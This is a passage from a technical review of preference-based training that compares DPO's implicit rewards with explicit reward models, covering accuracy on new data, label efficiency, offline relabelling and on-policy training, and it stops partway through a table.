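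In the third row, by contrast, the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate than the explicit one on maths and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The last row adds little, because both rewards were near chance. So the evidence that implicit rewards do as well or better in a new subject area comes mainly from the models trained on chat. Lin and colleagues found the explicit reward more accurate on nearly all their unfamiliar data, but most of their shifts were between collections of chat, summaries and question answering, where a change of wording probably matters more than a change of subject.

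The two papers also disagree about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap but the first row shows one of more than 10 points. Razin and colleagues suggest that unseen pairs from the same collection are a mild test of rewording, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. That doesn't explain why Lin and colleagues found no gap. The models and training settings differed, and either could be responsible.

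Two other differences between the rewards did not explain the gap. An explicit reward model uses only the representation at the end of the answer, while an implicit reward uses every position, and the early ones might be misleading. But the gap remained when the researchers trained explicit reward models on all positions. It also remained when they removed the reference policy from the implicit score.

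Their conclusions also hold for a third kind of reward model, which asks a language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. This score is also a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer rather than part of it.

### Whether judging requires generating

The gap may also arise because producing a good answer is harder than recognising one, a conjecture from earlier work that Lin and colleagues mention. DPO can raise an answer's implicit reward only by making the model more likely to produce that answer. On this view, a model trained with DPO has to learn to solve maths problems before it can mark answers to them, while an explicit reward model only has to learn to mark.

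Razin and colleagues show that the argument fails because an implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, not how large it is. They prove that an implicit reward can score correct answers at least $\delta$ points above incorrect ones even if the total probability of giving a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in $10^{30}$ attempts, the trained policy could judge answers perfectly and still need more than $10^{25}$ attempts to find a correct one.

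The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so the researchers also tested whether training finds one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. The preferred answer was a correct route, and the rejected answer listed the points in an order that did not form one. The language model had about 1 billion parameters.

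| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although its policy could not produce a single correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data. This is strong evidence against the claim that a policy must learn to generate correct answers to judge them. The evidence comes from one synthetic task, but the claim was general, so even one counterexample counts against it.

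The difference between generating answers and judging them may still matter for the quality of the trained policy. Shi and colleagues describe a hypothesis by Gokul Swamy and colleagues that the true reward is often simpler than the best policy, so learning the reward first narrows the search for the policy. Razin and colleagues accept that this may help explain why DPO policies often perform worse than policies from the two-stage method, but they object to using it to explain the accuracy of the rewards.

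### What a DPO policy has to fit

However, a reward's accuracy and a policy's quality are linked. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the two-stage method with unlimited data returns the best available policy for its reward model, and DPO returns the best available policy for its implicit reward. Any difference between the policies therefore comes from a difference between the rewards.

One of their examples shows how this can favour either method. Three answers, G, H and K, have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Suppose a network is so limited that it must place K exactly halfway between G and H.

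- **The policy has this limit.** People are evenly split between G and H, so DPO gives them the same implicit reward, and K must then get that reward too. All three answers keep a probability of one third, and the average reward is 0.67. A two-stage method with an accurate reward model does better by moving nearly all the probability to G or to H, which squeezes out K. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its average reward is close to 1.
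- **The reward model has this limit.** Now the reward model gives all three answers the same score, so the two-stage method leaves the policy unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns to avoid K.

Collecting new comparisons doesn't necessarily help DPO when its policy is too weak. In a numerical version of the first case, Shi and colleagues trained DPO on pairs sampled from its current policy, and it reached the same poor solution.

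The policy is the more likely of the two to be too weak, because it has to choose one token at a time. Shi and colleagues write out what it must learn. The best policy chooses each token $y_t$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\;e^{\,q^*(y_t)/\beta},$$

where $q^*$ is a Q-function for single tokens. For the last token of an answer, $q^*$ is the reward of the answer. For any earlier token, it is

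$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,q^*(s)/\beta}\big],$$

an average over the tokens $s$ with which the reference policy might continue.

Suppose a correct solution to a maths problem earns 2 and a wrong one 0, with $\beta$ at 1, and the reference policy reaches a correct solution 50% of the time when it starts with algebra and 10% of the time when it starts with a diagram. The two openings then have $q^*$ values of 1.43 and 0.49, so DPO has to multiply the ratio of the algebraic opening's probability to the diagram's by 2.6. If the reference policy were better with diagrams, these numbers would change even though the reward stayed the same. An explicit reward model only has to learn that correct solutions earn 2 and wrong ones 0.

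The formula may also explain why the Hamiltonian cycles caused no trouble. If the reference policy completes a correct answer once in a million attempts after some token, $q^*$ for that token is about 0.000006. Nearly all early tokens then have values near zero, so the policy has little to learn about them. The target should be most complicated when the reference policy succeeds often with some openings and rarely with others.

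A more complicated target can also take more labels to learn. To show this, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each answer has two tokens and each token has $d$ numerical features. The first token's contribution to the reward depends on only $k$ of these features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. They measure error by comparing the true and learned rewards on the $n$ training pairs:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(r^*(y_w^{(i)})-r^*(y_l^{(i)})\big)-\big(\hat r(y_w^{(i)})-\hat r(y_l^{(i)})\big)\Big]^2.$$

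For an explicit reward model, they use a fitting method that penalises non-zero weights and so favours rewards that depend on few features. With probability $1-\delta$, its error is at most

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d+k\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $O$ means "up to a constant factor" and $\delta$ is now a small chance of failure. For DPO the error is at least $\Omega(d/n)$, again up to a constant, whatever fitting method the developer uses. The penalty can't help DPO because its target for the first token includes the expected value of the second token under the reference policy. In this task, that value depends on many features, so the target is no longer sparse.

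Ignoring constants and the $\delta$ term, the explicit reward model has the smaller bound only while $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the bounds at 100,000 pairs are about 0.03 for the explicit reward model and 0.10 for DPO. They meet at roughly 1.1 million pairs. With more pairs than that, the explicit reward model has no proven advantage, but it has no disadvantage either, because fitting it without the penalty also gives an error of order $d/n$.

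The theorem assumes that both methods are given the correct weights for the second token, and that every answer in the training data repeats one token twice. Razin and colleagues object that the result depends on an unusual form of reward model and a fitting method tailored to one particular reward. Experiments give the result some independent support. Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, using labels for overall quality in one test and for safety in another. In both tests, explicit rewards outperformed implicit ones as the number of labels fell.

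### Measurements from 2026

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether rewards can adapt to what a user asks for. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, and prompts that each suited one of those answers best. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. Across 1,097 sets of answers, the test measured how often a reward scored the most suitable answer higher than one of the others.

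An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters from the Tulu 3 family chose correctly 62.7% of the time. The implicit reward of the family's DPO model, which has the same architecture and size, scored 55.4%. This gap of about 7 points matches the largest that Lin and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence about the two forms of reward because Zhou and Li do not establish that the two models learned from the same labels. The best explicit reward model of similar size scored 70.0%, another 7 points higher, so training data can make as much difference as the form of the reward.

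Zhou and Li tested some far larger models, with up to 685 billion parameters, but they instructed these ordinary language models to act as judges and did not compute their implicit rewards. The direct comparisons of implicit and explicit rewards by Lin, Razin, Shi and their colleagues also used models of at most 8 billion parameters. It is an open question whether the gap shrinks in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

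Other work from 2026 tries to repair the implicit reward. Because the score is a sum over tokens, a developer can in principle use it to find the step where a long solution went wrong. But in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training constrains only the total, so the score of a single step may mean little. If a three-step solution should score 2, step scores of 1, 1 and 0 fit as well as −3, 0 and 5.

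One method keeps the ratio of probabilities but trains it differently. For every partial solution, it computes the average log-ratio per token so far and trains that average to predict whether the finished solution was correct. The labels come from an automatic check of the final answer, so nobody has to mark individual steps. On a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning steps, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 39.1 out of 100 after this training, compared with 27.8 with an ordinary DPO reward and 25.4 with an earlier method that trained the ratio on whole solutions.

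The gain was smaller when the model had to pick the best of several complete solutions, with 28.1% of its picks correct against 25.1% for the DPO reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that much of the weakness comes from training the ratio on whole answers and then using it to score parts of them, not from the ratio itself. These comparisons do not include an explicit reward model trained on the same data, so they show that an implicit reward can improve but not that it can match an explicit one.

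## Using a reward model to label new data

A reward model that can accurately score unfamiliar answers can do most of the labelling. People compare a few thousand pairs, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the model then scores as many new answers or movements as training needs. Each extra score takes a little computing time instead of several seconds of a person's attention. Reinforcement learning usually needs this automatic scoring because a policy may have to make millions of attempts before it performs well.

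### How far a few thousand labels go

Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play seven Atari games, using 5,500 human comparisons for each game. Each policy played for 50 million timesteps, over 900 hours at the game's speed. Ziegler and colleagues trained language models for two million episodes, each with one prompt and one answer. They used 5,000 labels to teach a style of writing and 60,000 to teach summarisation.

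| Task | Human labels | Scored during training | Scored per label | Scored for each one a person saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 5,500 | 2 million clips | 364 | 182 |
| Continuing a story in a given style | 5,000 | 2 million answers | 400 | 100 |
| Summarising | 60,000 | 2 million answers | 33 | 8 |

The Atari row counts clips of 25 timesteps because the games ran as one continuous episode. The last column is lower than the one before it because each label covers several items. Atari labellers compared two clips at a time, and Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the best of four answers.

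Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared 5,500 pairs of Atari clips in about five hours. At that speed, comparing all two million clips in pairs would have taken about 1,000 hours. The researchers estimated that the five hours cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing, and concluded that there was already little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

Getting many reward-model scores from each label is useful only if the resulting policy performs well. On the Atari games Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated labels gave results close to training on the game's own score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, simulated labels never matched training on the score. Human labels often did about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. In the simulated robot tasks, 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward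 also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

For the style tasks, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 86% to 88% of comparisons. Using 20,000 labels instead of 5,000 made no clear difference. For summaries, the effect of more labels was less consistent. People preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 in 40% of comparisons on Reddit posts, but in 62% on news articles.

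A reward model also repeats the labellers' habits when it labels new data. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers had not meant to reward copying, and suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

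Each label influences many scores, so the choice of which pairs people judge matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for choosing pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but that pair's winner is already clear, so a label for the second pair is more useful. On real and synthetic preference data, their methods needed fewer labels than existing methods.

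### A small evaluator that labelled nine times more data

In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested using a reward model to extend a small number of labels to more data. They started with 16,800 unlabeled prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on example answers.

1. The model wrote four answers to each prompt.
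2. GPT, standing in for a human expert, graded 1,700 of the answers from 0 to 5 and gave reasons.
3. The researchers trained a second copy of Llama 2 on 1,500 of these grades to produce grades of its own, and used the rest to choose the best version.
4. This evaluator graded the remaining answers. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair for DPO, which gave about 15,000 pairs.

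The evaluator thus labelled about nine times as many pairs as the budget would have covered directly. DPO on these pairs raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.2% to 4.3% and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 43.1% to 44.1%. When the pairs were built directly from GPT's grades, without the evaluator, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

The gains are small, and on AlpacaEval 2 the variation between runs was about half as large as the gain. The study also doesn't show that more grades help. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.4 points with 1,200 grades and 0.9 points with 4,800. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a more accurate evaluator can lead to over-optimisation, but noise could also explain the difference. On a set of harder reasoning problems, the policy got worse as the evaluator labelled more new prompts. The study supports only the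 narrow conclusion that a small number of grades helps more when used to train an evaluator than when used to label pairs directly.

### Relabelling recorded robot behaviour

In the offline version of the two-stage method, a reward model scores a large log of recorded movements, and the policy then learns from the log without trying new actions.

The benefit is uncertain even when the labelled part of the log has true rewards, which are more informative than preferences. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares using a learned reward with simply giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible. The hopping tasks had 10,000 labelled steps and a million unlabelled ones. The last row of the table gives success rates in per cent, and the other rows give benchmark scores on which about 100 is expert performance.

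| Task and type of unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Learned reward | Zero reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, random movements | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopping robot, mediocre movements | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Robot arm, doors and drawers | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

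The learned reward did worse than zero reward in every row, and in four of the five it did worse than ignoring the unlabelled data. Yu and colleagues explain this with an expression for the error that wrong rewards add to the policy's expected performance:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_{\text{data}}(s,a)-d_{\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big).$$

Here $d_{\text{data}}$ and $d_\pi$ are how often the recordings and the learned policy take an action in a state, $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the assigned one. Suppose an action makes up 10% of the recorded steps and has a true reward of 0.2, but the reward model gives it 0.7, so the policy learns to take it 30% of the time. The term is then (0.1 − 0.3) × (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.10, which adds to the error. If the assigned reward were zero and the frequencies stayed the same, the term would be (0.1 − 0.3) × 0.2 = −0.04, which reduces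 the error. A zero label can only be too low, but a learned reward is sometimes too high, and the policy learns to favor the actions where it is.

Zero reward also fails in some cases. When the labelled data came from a mediocre hopping policy and the unlabelled data from random movements, it scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 for the labelled data alone. On the door-closing robot-arm task, training with the learned reward led to success 99% of the time, compared with 12% for zero reward. Zero reward is also harder to apply to preference labels, because comparisons don't fix a zero point and a developer has to decide what the lowest reward is.

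Later methods keep the learned reward but guard against overestimates. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they are uncertain. With this penalty, adding unlabelled data provably improves the guarantee on the policy's performance if the data are at least moderate in size or quality. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) generate new clips with a learned model of the environment, label them with a reward model, and keep only labels with high confidence and low variance. They report performance comparable to the standard method with fewer human labels.

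Logged data can help with preference labels because they show what each action leads to, so people only have to supply the goal. *OPRIDE* (2026) picks clips from a log for people to compare, then labels the whole log with the learned reward. It splits the policy's error into a part due to limited recordings and a part due to limited comparisons. When recordings far outnumber comparisons, the log shrinks the second part by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ compared with learning purely online, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the unlabelled log to learn which futures tend to follow each step, then scores the step by averaging over those futures. This helps to show which steps in a preferred clip deserve the credit.

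Good scores on these benchmarks don't prove that the learned reward was accurate. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and Kolobov, 2023) found that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms produce good policies even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. These algorithms penalise actions that the recordings don't cover, so the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, which is often good already. A fair test of relabelling therefore needs a comparison with zero or wrong rewards, as in Yu and colleagues' study.

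### What IPL does with unlabelled recordings

IPL trains no reward model, but it still uses unlabelled recordings when it fits the value function $V$, applies its regulariser, and trains the policy to imitate the better recorded actions. Hejna and Sadigh found that adding unlabelled data when fitting $V$ improved performance. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024), whose rival method was not given the full set of recordings, describes IPL's access to them as an advantage.

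The regulariser does more than keep the rewards small. For each recorded step it adds a penalty proportional to

$$\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2,$$

which is also the error that ordinary Q-learning would minimise if the reward for that step were zero. If an unlabelled recording shows the arm reaching for a can and arriving in a state worth 0.9, the penalty pulls the Q-value of the reach towards 0.81. Value that the labels have attached to gripping the can therefore flows back to steps that nobody has judged. In effect, IPL gives unlabelled steps the same zero reward as Yu and colleagues did, but only as a soft pull. The zero also has a different meaning. In their study it was the lowest possible reward, while IPL keeps its implied rewards centred near zero, so an unlabelled step counts as average.

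IPL therefore loses less by lacking a reward model than one might expect. In Hejna and Sadigh's main benchmarks, IPL and the two-stage methods learned from the same unlabelled recordings, and IPL scored about as well as the plain reward model on most datasets. Their tests with different numbers of labels don't test this, because the labelled clips were the only recordings used.

IPL cannot turn a log into a labelled dataset for other uses. Its preference loss still needs pairs that somebody has judged. Its implied rewards change as the policy improves, so there is no fixed set of scores to save, share with another team or use with a different learning algorithm. A developer also cannot use IPL to pick out the good attempts in a log before training a policy, because that training produces the implied rewards. An explicit reward model can score the log for all of these uses as soon as it has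 been fitted to the labels.

### Whether a reward model adds information

One objection to label-spreading is that a reward model cannot know more about people's preferences than its labels contain. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, take it from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $W$ be what people want, $D$ the labels they gave, and $S$ the scores that a reward model computes from those labels. Then

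$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so Ziegler and colleagues' 5,000 style labels carried at most 10,000 bits about their labellers' taste. The two million scores computed from them cannot carry more.

The inequality is correct, but it applies only to the information the scores get from the labels. A reward model also starts from a language model that has learned a lot from human writing. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier evidence that such models can learn to recognise positive or negative sentiment from very few examples. The model needed the 5,000 labels only to learn that the labellers wanted cheerful prose, not to learn what such prose looks like. New prompts and recordings also provide information about the situations in which the policy will have to act.

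Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. To learn that the exit is the goal, a reward model needs only some runs that reach the exit, labelled as better than runs that don't. Reinforcement learning can then work out the directions from the goal and the layout. Learning the best policy directly from comparisons would require labels that settle which direction is better at every point in the maze.

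This doesn't yet explain why a separate reward model should do better than DPO, since a DPO policy starts from the same language model. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method and DPO reach the same result, however few labels there are, if training is exact and the networks can express the same rewards and the best policy. So any advantage has to come from the ways real training departs from these assumptions.

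In one experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the policy and the reward model were started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same labels. The reward model ranked 25 new answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO. The resulting policy beat one trained by DPO on the human labels with the same number of updates. The procedure also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on those labels. Part of the gain may come from training on the policy's own answers, but the labels clearly contained information that DPO had not extracted.

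Two further tests bear directly on labelling:

- **New prompts.** Adding prompts from another dataset, which nearly tripled the amount of training data, barely improved the win rate.
- **New labels for the same kind of answers.** When GPT-4o supplied the original labels, a policy trained on the reward model's labels did about as well as one trained on GPT-4o's.

The second result shows that a reward model can replace the labeller it learned from. The first suggests that wider coverage of prompts was not what made the reward model useful, at least in this task. Chen, Wang and colleagues, however, saw steady gains on AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU as their evaluator labelled more prompts. They had far fewer labels, and their new prompts came from a different source than the examples used to train the starting model, so extra prompts could add more.

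Swamy and colleagues think these results support their hypothesis that the reward is simpler to learn than the best policy. Under this hypothesis, the reward model makes better use of the information already in the labels and the language model, without adding new information about preferences.

### A DPO policy as its own labeller

If the implicit reward is good enough, a DPO policy can label new data without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could make good use of unlabelled prompts this way.

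Chen, Liu and colleagues tested part of this with their method DICE. A policy trained with DPO generated 16 answers to each prompt, and they used its implicit reward to pick the best and worst. They then ran another round of DPO on these pairs, mixed with some of the policy's original training data from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. The prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so DICE added new answers but no new prompts. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds, corrected for length.

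| How training continued | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, already trained with DPO | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original labels | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| The policy, prompted to act as a judge, labelled the pairs | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| The implicit reward labelled the pairs | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The implicit reward needed a length correction before it worked this well. Without one, the answers it ranked higher were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it ranked lower. Subtracting a small penalty for each character removed this bias. In a test with Zephyr that used only the newly labelled pairs, the penalty raised the win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. DICE also stopped improving after about three rounds.

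Chen, Liu and colleagues then compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same 60,000 pairs. On 500 pairs of the policy's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the explicit one 62.4%. An outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs reached 65.6%. The choice of test pairs weakens this evidence for self-labelling, because all 500 came from the dataset that DICE had built. The implicit reward had already chosen these answers as the best and worst of 16, so its scores within each pair were far apart. An explicit reward model might also look better on pairs chosen by its own scores.

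Other comparisons also favour the explicit model, including Lin and colleagues' experiments with repeated rounds of DPO and Zhou and Li's test of fitting answers to users' requests. Swamy and colleagues found that a DPO policy could improve its results by filtering its answers with its own implicit reward, but a separate reward model ranked the answers significantly better. Self-labelling is workable when a developer has only a DPO policy and its reference policy, but most of the evidence suggests that a separate model trained on the same labels would label new data better.

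### A general AI judge

A developer can also give an ordinary language model written instructions for comparing answers, instead of training it on preferences. The quality of the labels depends heavily on the judge. In the DICE experiments, the judge was the 7- or 8-billion-parameter policy itself, and its labels helped only a little. It gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, so many of the 16 answers to each prompt must have tied. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that such coarse scores are a poor signal when most answers are good.

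Stronger judges do better. In one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o supplied all the labels, and both DPO and the reward model learned from them. Chen, Wang and colleagues also used GPT for their 1,700 grades, but trained a small evaluator for the rest because having GPT label everything would have cost too much. A judge can therefore replace the human labellers, and a reward model trained on its labels can label more data.

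The data processing inequality doesn't limit a general judge in the same way, because its judgements come from its own training and the written instructions rather than from the developer's labels. This helps when labels are scarce, but the policy then learns the judge's preferences instead of those of the people the developer wanted to consult. The experiments provide little evidence of how far the two differ, because GPT models supplied the labels, judged the final policies or did both. A policy that learned GPT's preferences would score well whether or not people shared them.

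## Training on the policy's own fresh answers

A reward model can score new answers as soon as the policy writes them, so a developer can train the policy on its current answers instead of an earlier model's. Researchers call these current answers on-policy data, and they call training on a fixed collection of labelled pairs offline training. On-policy training follows the same loop as the two-stage method. The policy writes answers, a scorer grades them, a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the better ones, and the updated policy writes the next batch. The scorer is often an explicit reward model, but it doesn't have to be.

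People can score the answers if training has only a few long rounds. But the policy may change thousands of times within a round, and only an automatic scorer is fast enough to score fresh answers after each change.

### Where the score enters

In PPO, the score sets the direction and size of each update. From the score, less the KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts the value model's forecast $V(x)$ of what the policy would earn on that prompt. The result is the advantage:

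$$A(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-V(x).$$

Training then maximises the average of $A$ times $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer. If the value model predicted 1 and the answer's reward after the penalty was 3, the advantage $A$ is 2 and the answer becomes more likely. If the reward was 0, the advantage is −1 and the answer becomes less likely. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the ratio.

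Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, needs no value model. According to *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because GRPO subtracts the average, it doesn't matter that a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point.

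Iterative DPO uses the score only to decide which answer wins. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe in *RLHF Workflow*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had trained to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair. DPO then trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far, with the starting model as the reference policy in every round.

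On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the starting model won 10.2% of comparisons, ordinary DPO 22.5% and iterative DPO 31.3%. The reward model had learned from a broad mixture of public preference datasets, so some of the gain may come from those extra labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, a closely related method that refreshes the pairs at every training step and needs a reward model but no value model.

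Turning scores into winners and losers discards the size of the score gap. A pair with scores of 3 and 0 then trains the policy in the same way as a pair with scores of 1.1 and 1.0. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore weights each pair by the sigmoid of its score gap, multiplied by a constant. With a constant of 1, these two pairs get weights of 0.95 and 0.52.

They also measured how long each step of online DPO takes. Writing the answers took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1%, and scoring 0.1%. The reward model therefore adds little running time, although the developer still has to train it. To save time, Chen, Chen and colleagues rewrote answers only for the prompts whose current answers scored lowest. This made training 1.27 to 1.56 times faster and kept most of the benefit.

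On-policy training can only choose among answers that the policy writes, so if the policy samples 16 answers to a prompt and all are wrong, the best of them is wrong too. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* describes online preference methods as reshaping a policy's existing behavior more than broadening it.

### Why a fixed set of pairs is not enough

A preference label compares two particular answers, so it doesn't directly rate a third that the policy writes later. To update on new answers, PPO needs a score for each one, and iterative DPO needs to know which of two is better. A developer could compute a new answer's implicit reward from a DPO policy, but that policy would then be serving as a scorer.

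The policy can move far from its labelled data. Dong and colleagues cite an early Anthropic training run in which the average ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy passed $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. A dataset sampled from the starting policy would almost never contain such answers, however many answers people labelled.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares how many labels are needed with and without fresh answers, for a simplified kind of policy. If all the pairs come from the starting policy, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where $C$ is large when the starting policy rarely gives the answers that would reveal what the best policy looks like. If each round samples from the latest policy,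 about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels are enough. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, that is 10,000$C$ against 4.6$C$, ignoring constants. Sampling from the latest policy takes fewer labels because each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next answers are more informative.

The proof assumes that somebody with the true preferences labels every new batch. A reward model fitted once to the old labels can only approximate those judgements, so the theorem supports collecting fresh human labels more strongly than it supports the usual automatic loop.

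### DPO and PPO on answers that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can happen to an answer outside the data. A prompt has three possible answers, L, M and N, and the only label ranks L above M.

| Policy | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
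| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the trained policy's probabilities for L and M, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. It is zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if L is unlikely, so it does not penalize the policy for putting 90% of its probability on N. PPO cannot reach this policy because the reference policy never gives N, which makes the KL penalty for using it infinite.

The example depends on N starting with zero probability, but a real language model gives every answer some probability. If N had started at 0.1, a reward model fitted to the single label could have scored N above L, and PPO would then have favoured N too. In practice, PPO samples answers like N during training, so the reward model scores them and the KL penalty counts against them, whereas DPO's loss contains only L and M.

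In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some unlabelled answers, but PPO kept their probability low.

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on language models, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for the safety tests below and a Code Llama model with 34 billion for the programming test. The helpfulness score is relative to a published safety-trained model.

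| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but gave less helpful answers. On the programming problems, the model trained with DPO wrote meaningless code. The programming scores came from automatic tests, not a learned reward model, so this result compares learning algorithms and is only weak evidence about reward models.

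PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, PPO with basic settings cut the model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. Well-tuned PPO achieved these gains in 2024, when many academic benchmarks still favoured DPO.

### The same labels with different sampling

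Xu and colleagues changed the algorithm and the sampling together. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to isolate the effect of sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human labellers to relabel four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and comparisons of chatbots.

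The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from those labels. For the on-policy version, the researchers trained a second preference model of the same size on the same labels. The policy generated pairs of answers, this model chose the better answer in each pair, and the policy trained on those choices. Both versions used the IPO loss, which pulls the difference between the two answers' log-ratios towards a fixed target.

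The team used the 11-billion-parameter model to measure how often each policy beat a strong reference system, and plotted the result against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Performance rose and then fell for both the on-policy and offline versions, as the policies over-optimised their training signal. But at the same KL divergence the on-policy version generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful answers. The team tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the on-policy method, so tuning doesn't explain the gap.

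They tested five explanations, and none accounted for the whole gap:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
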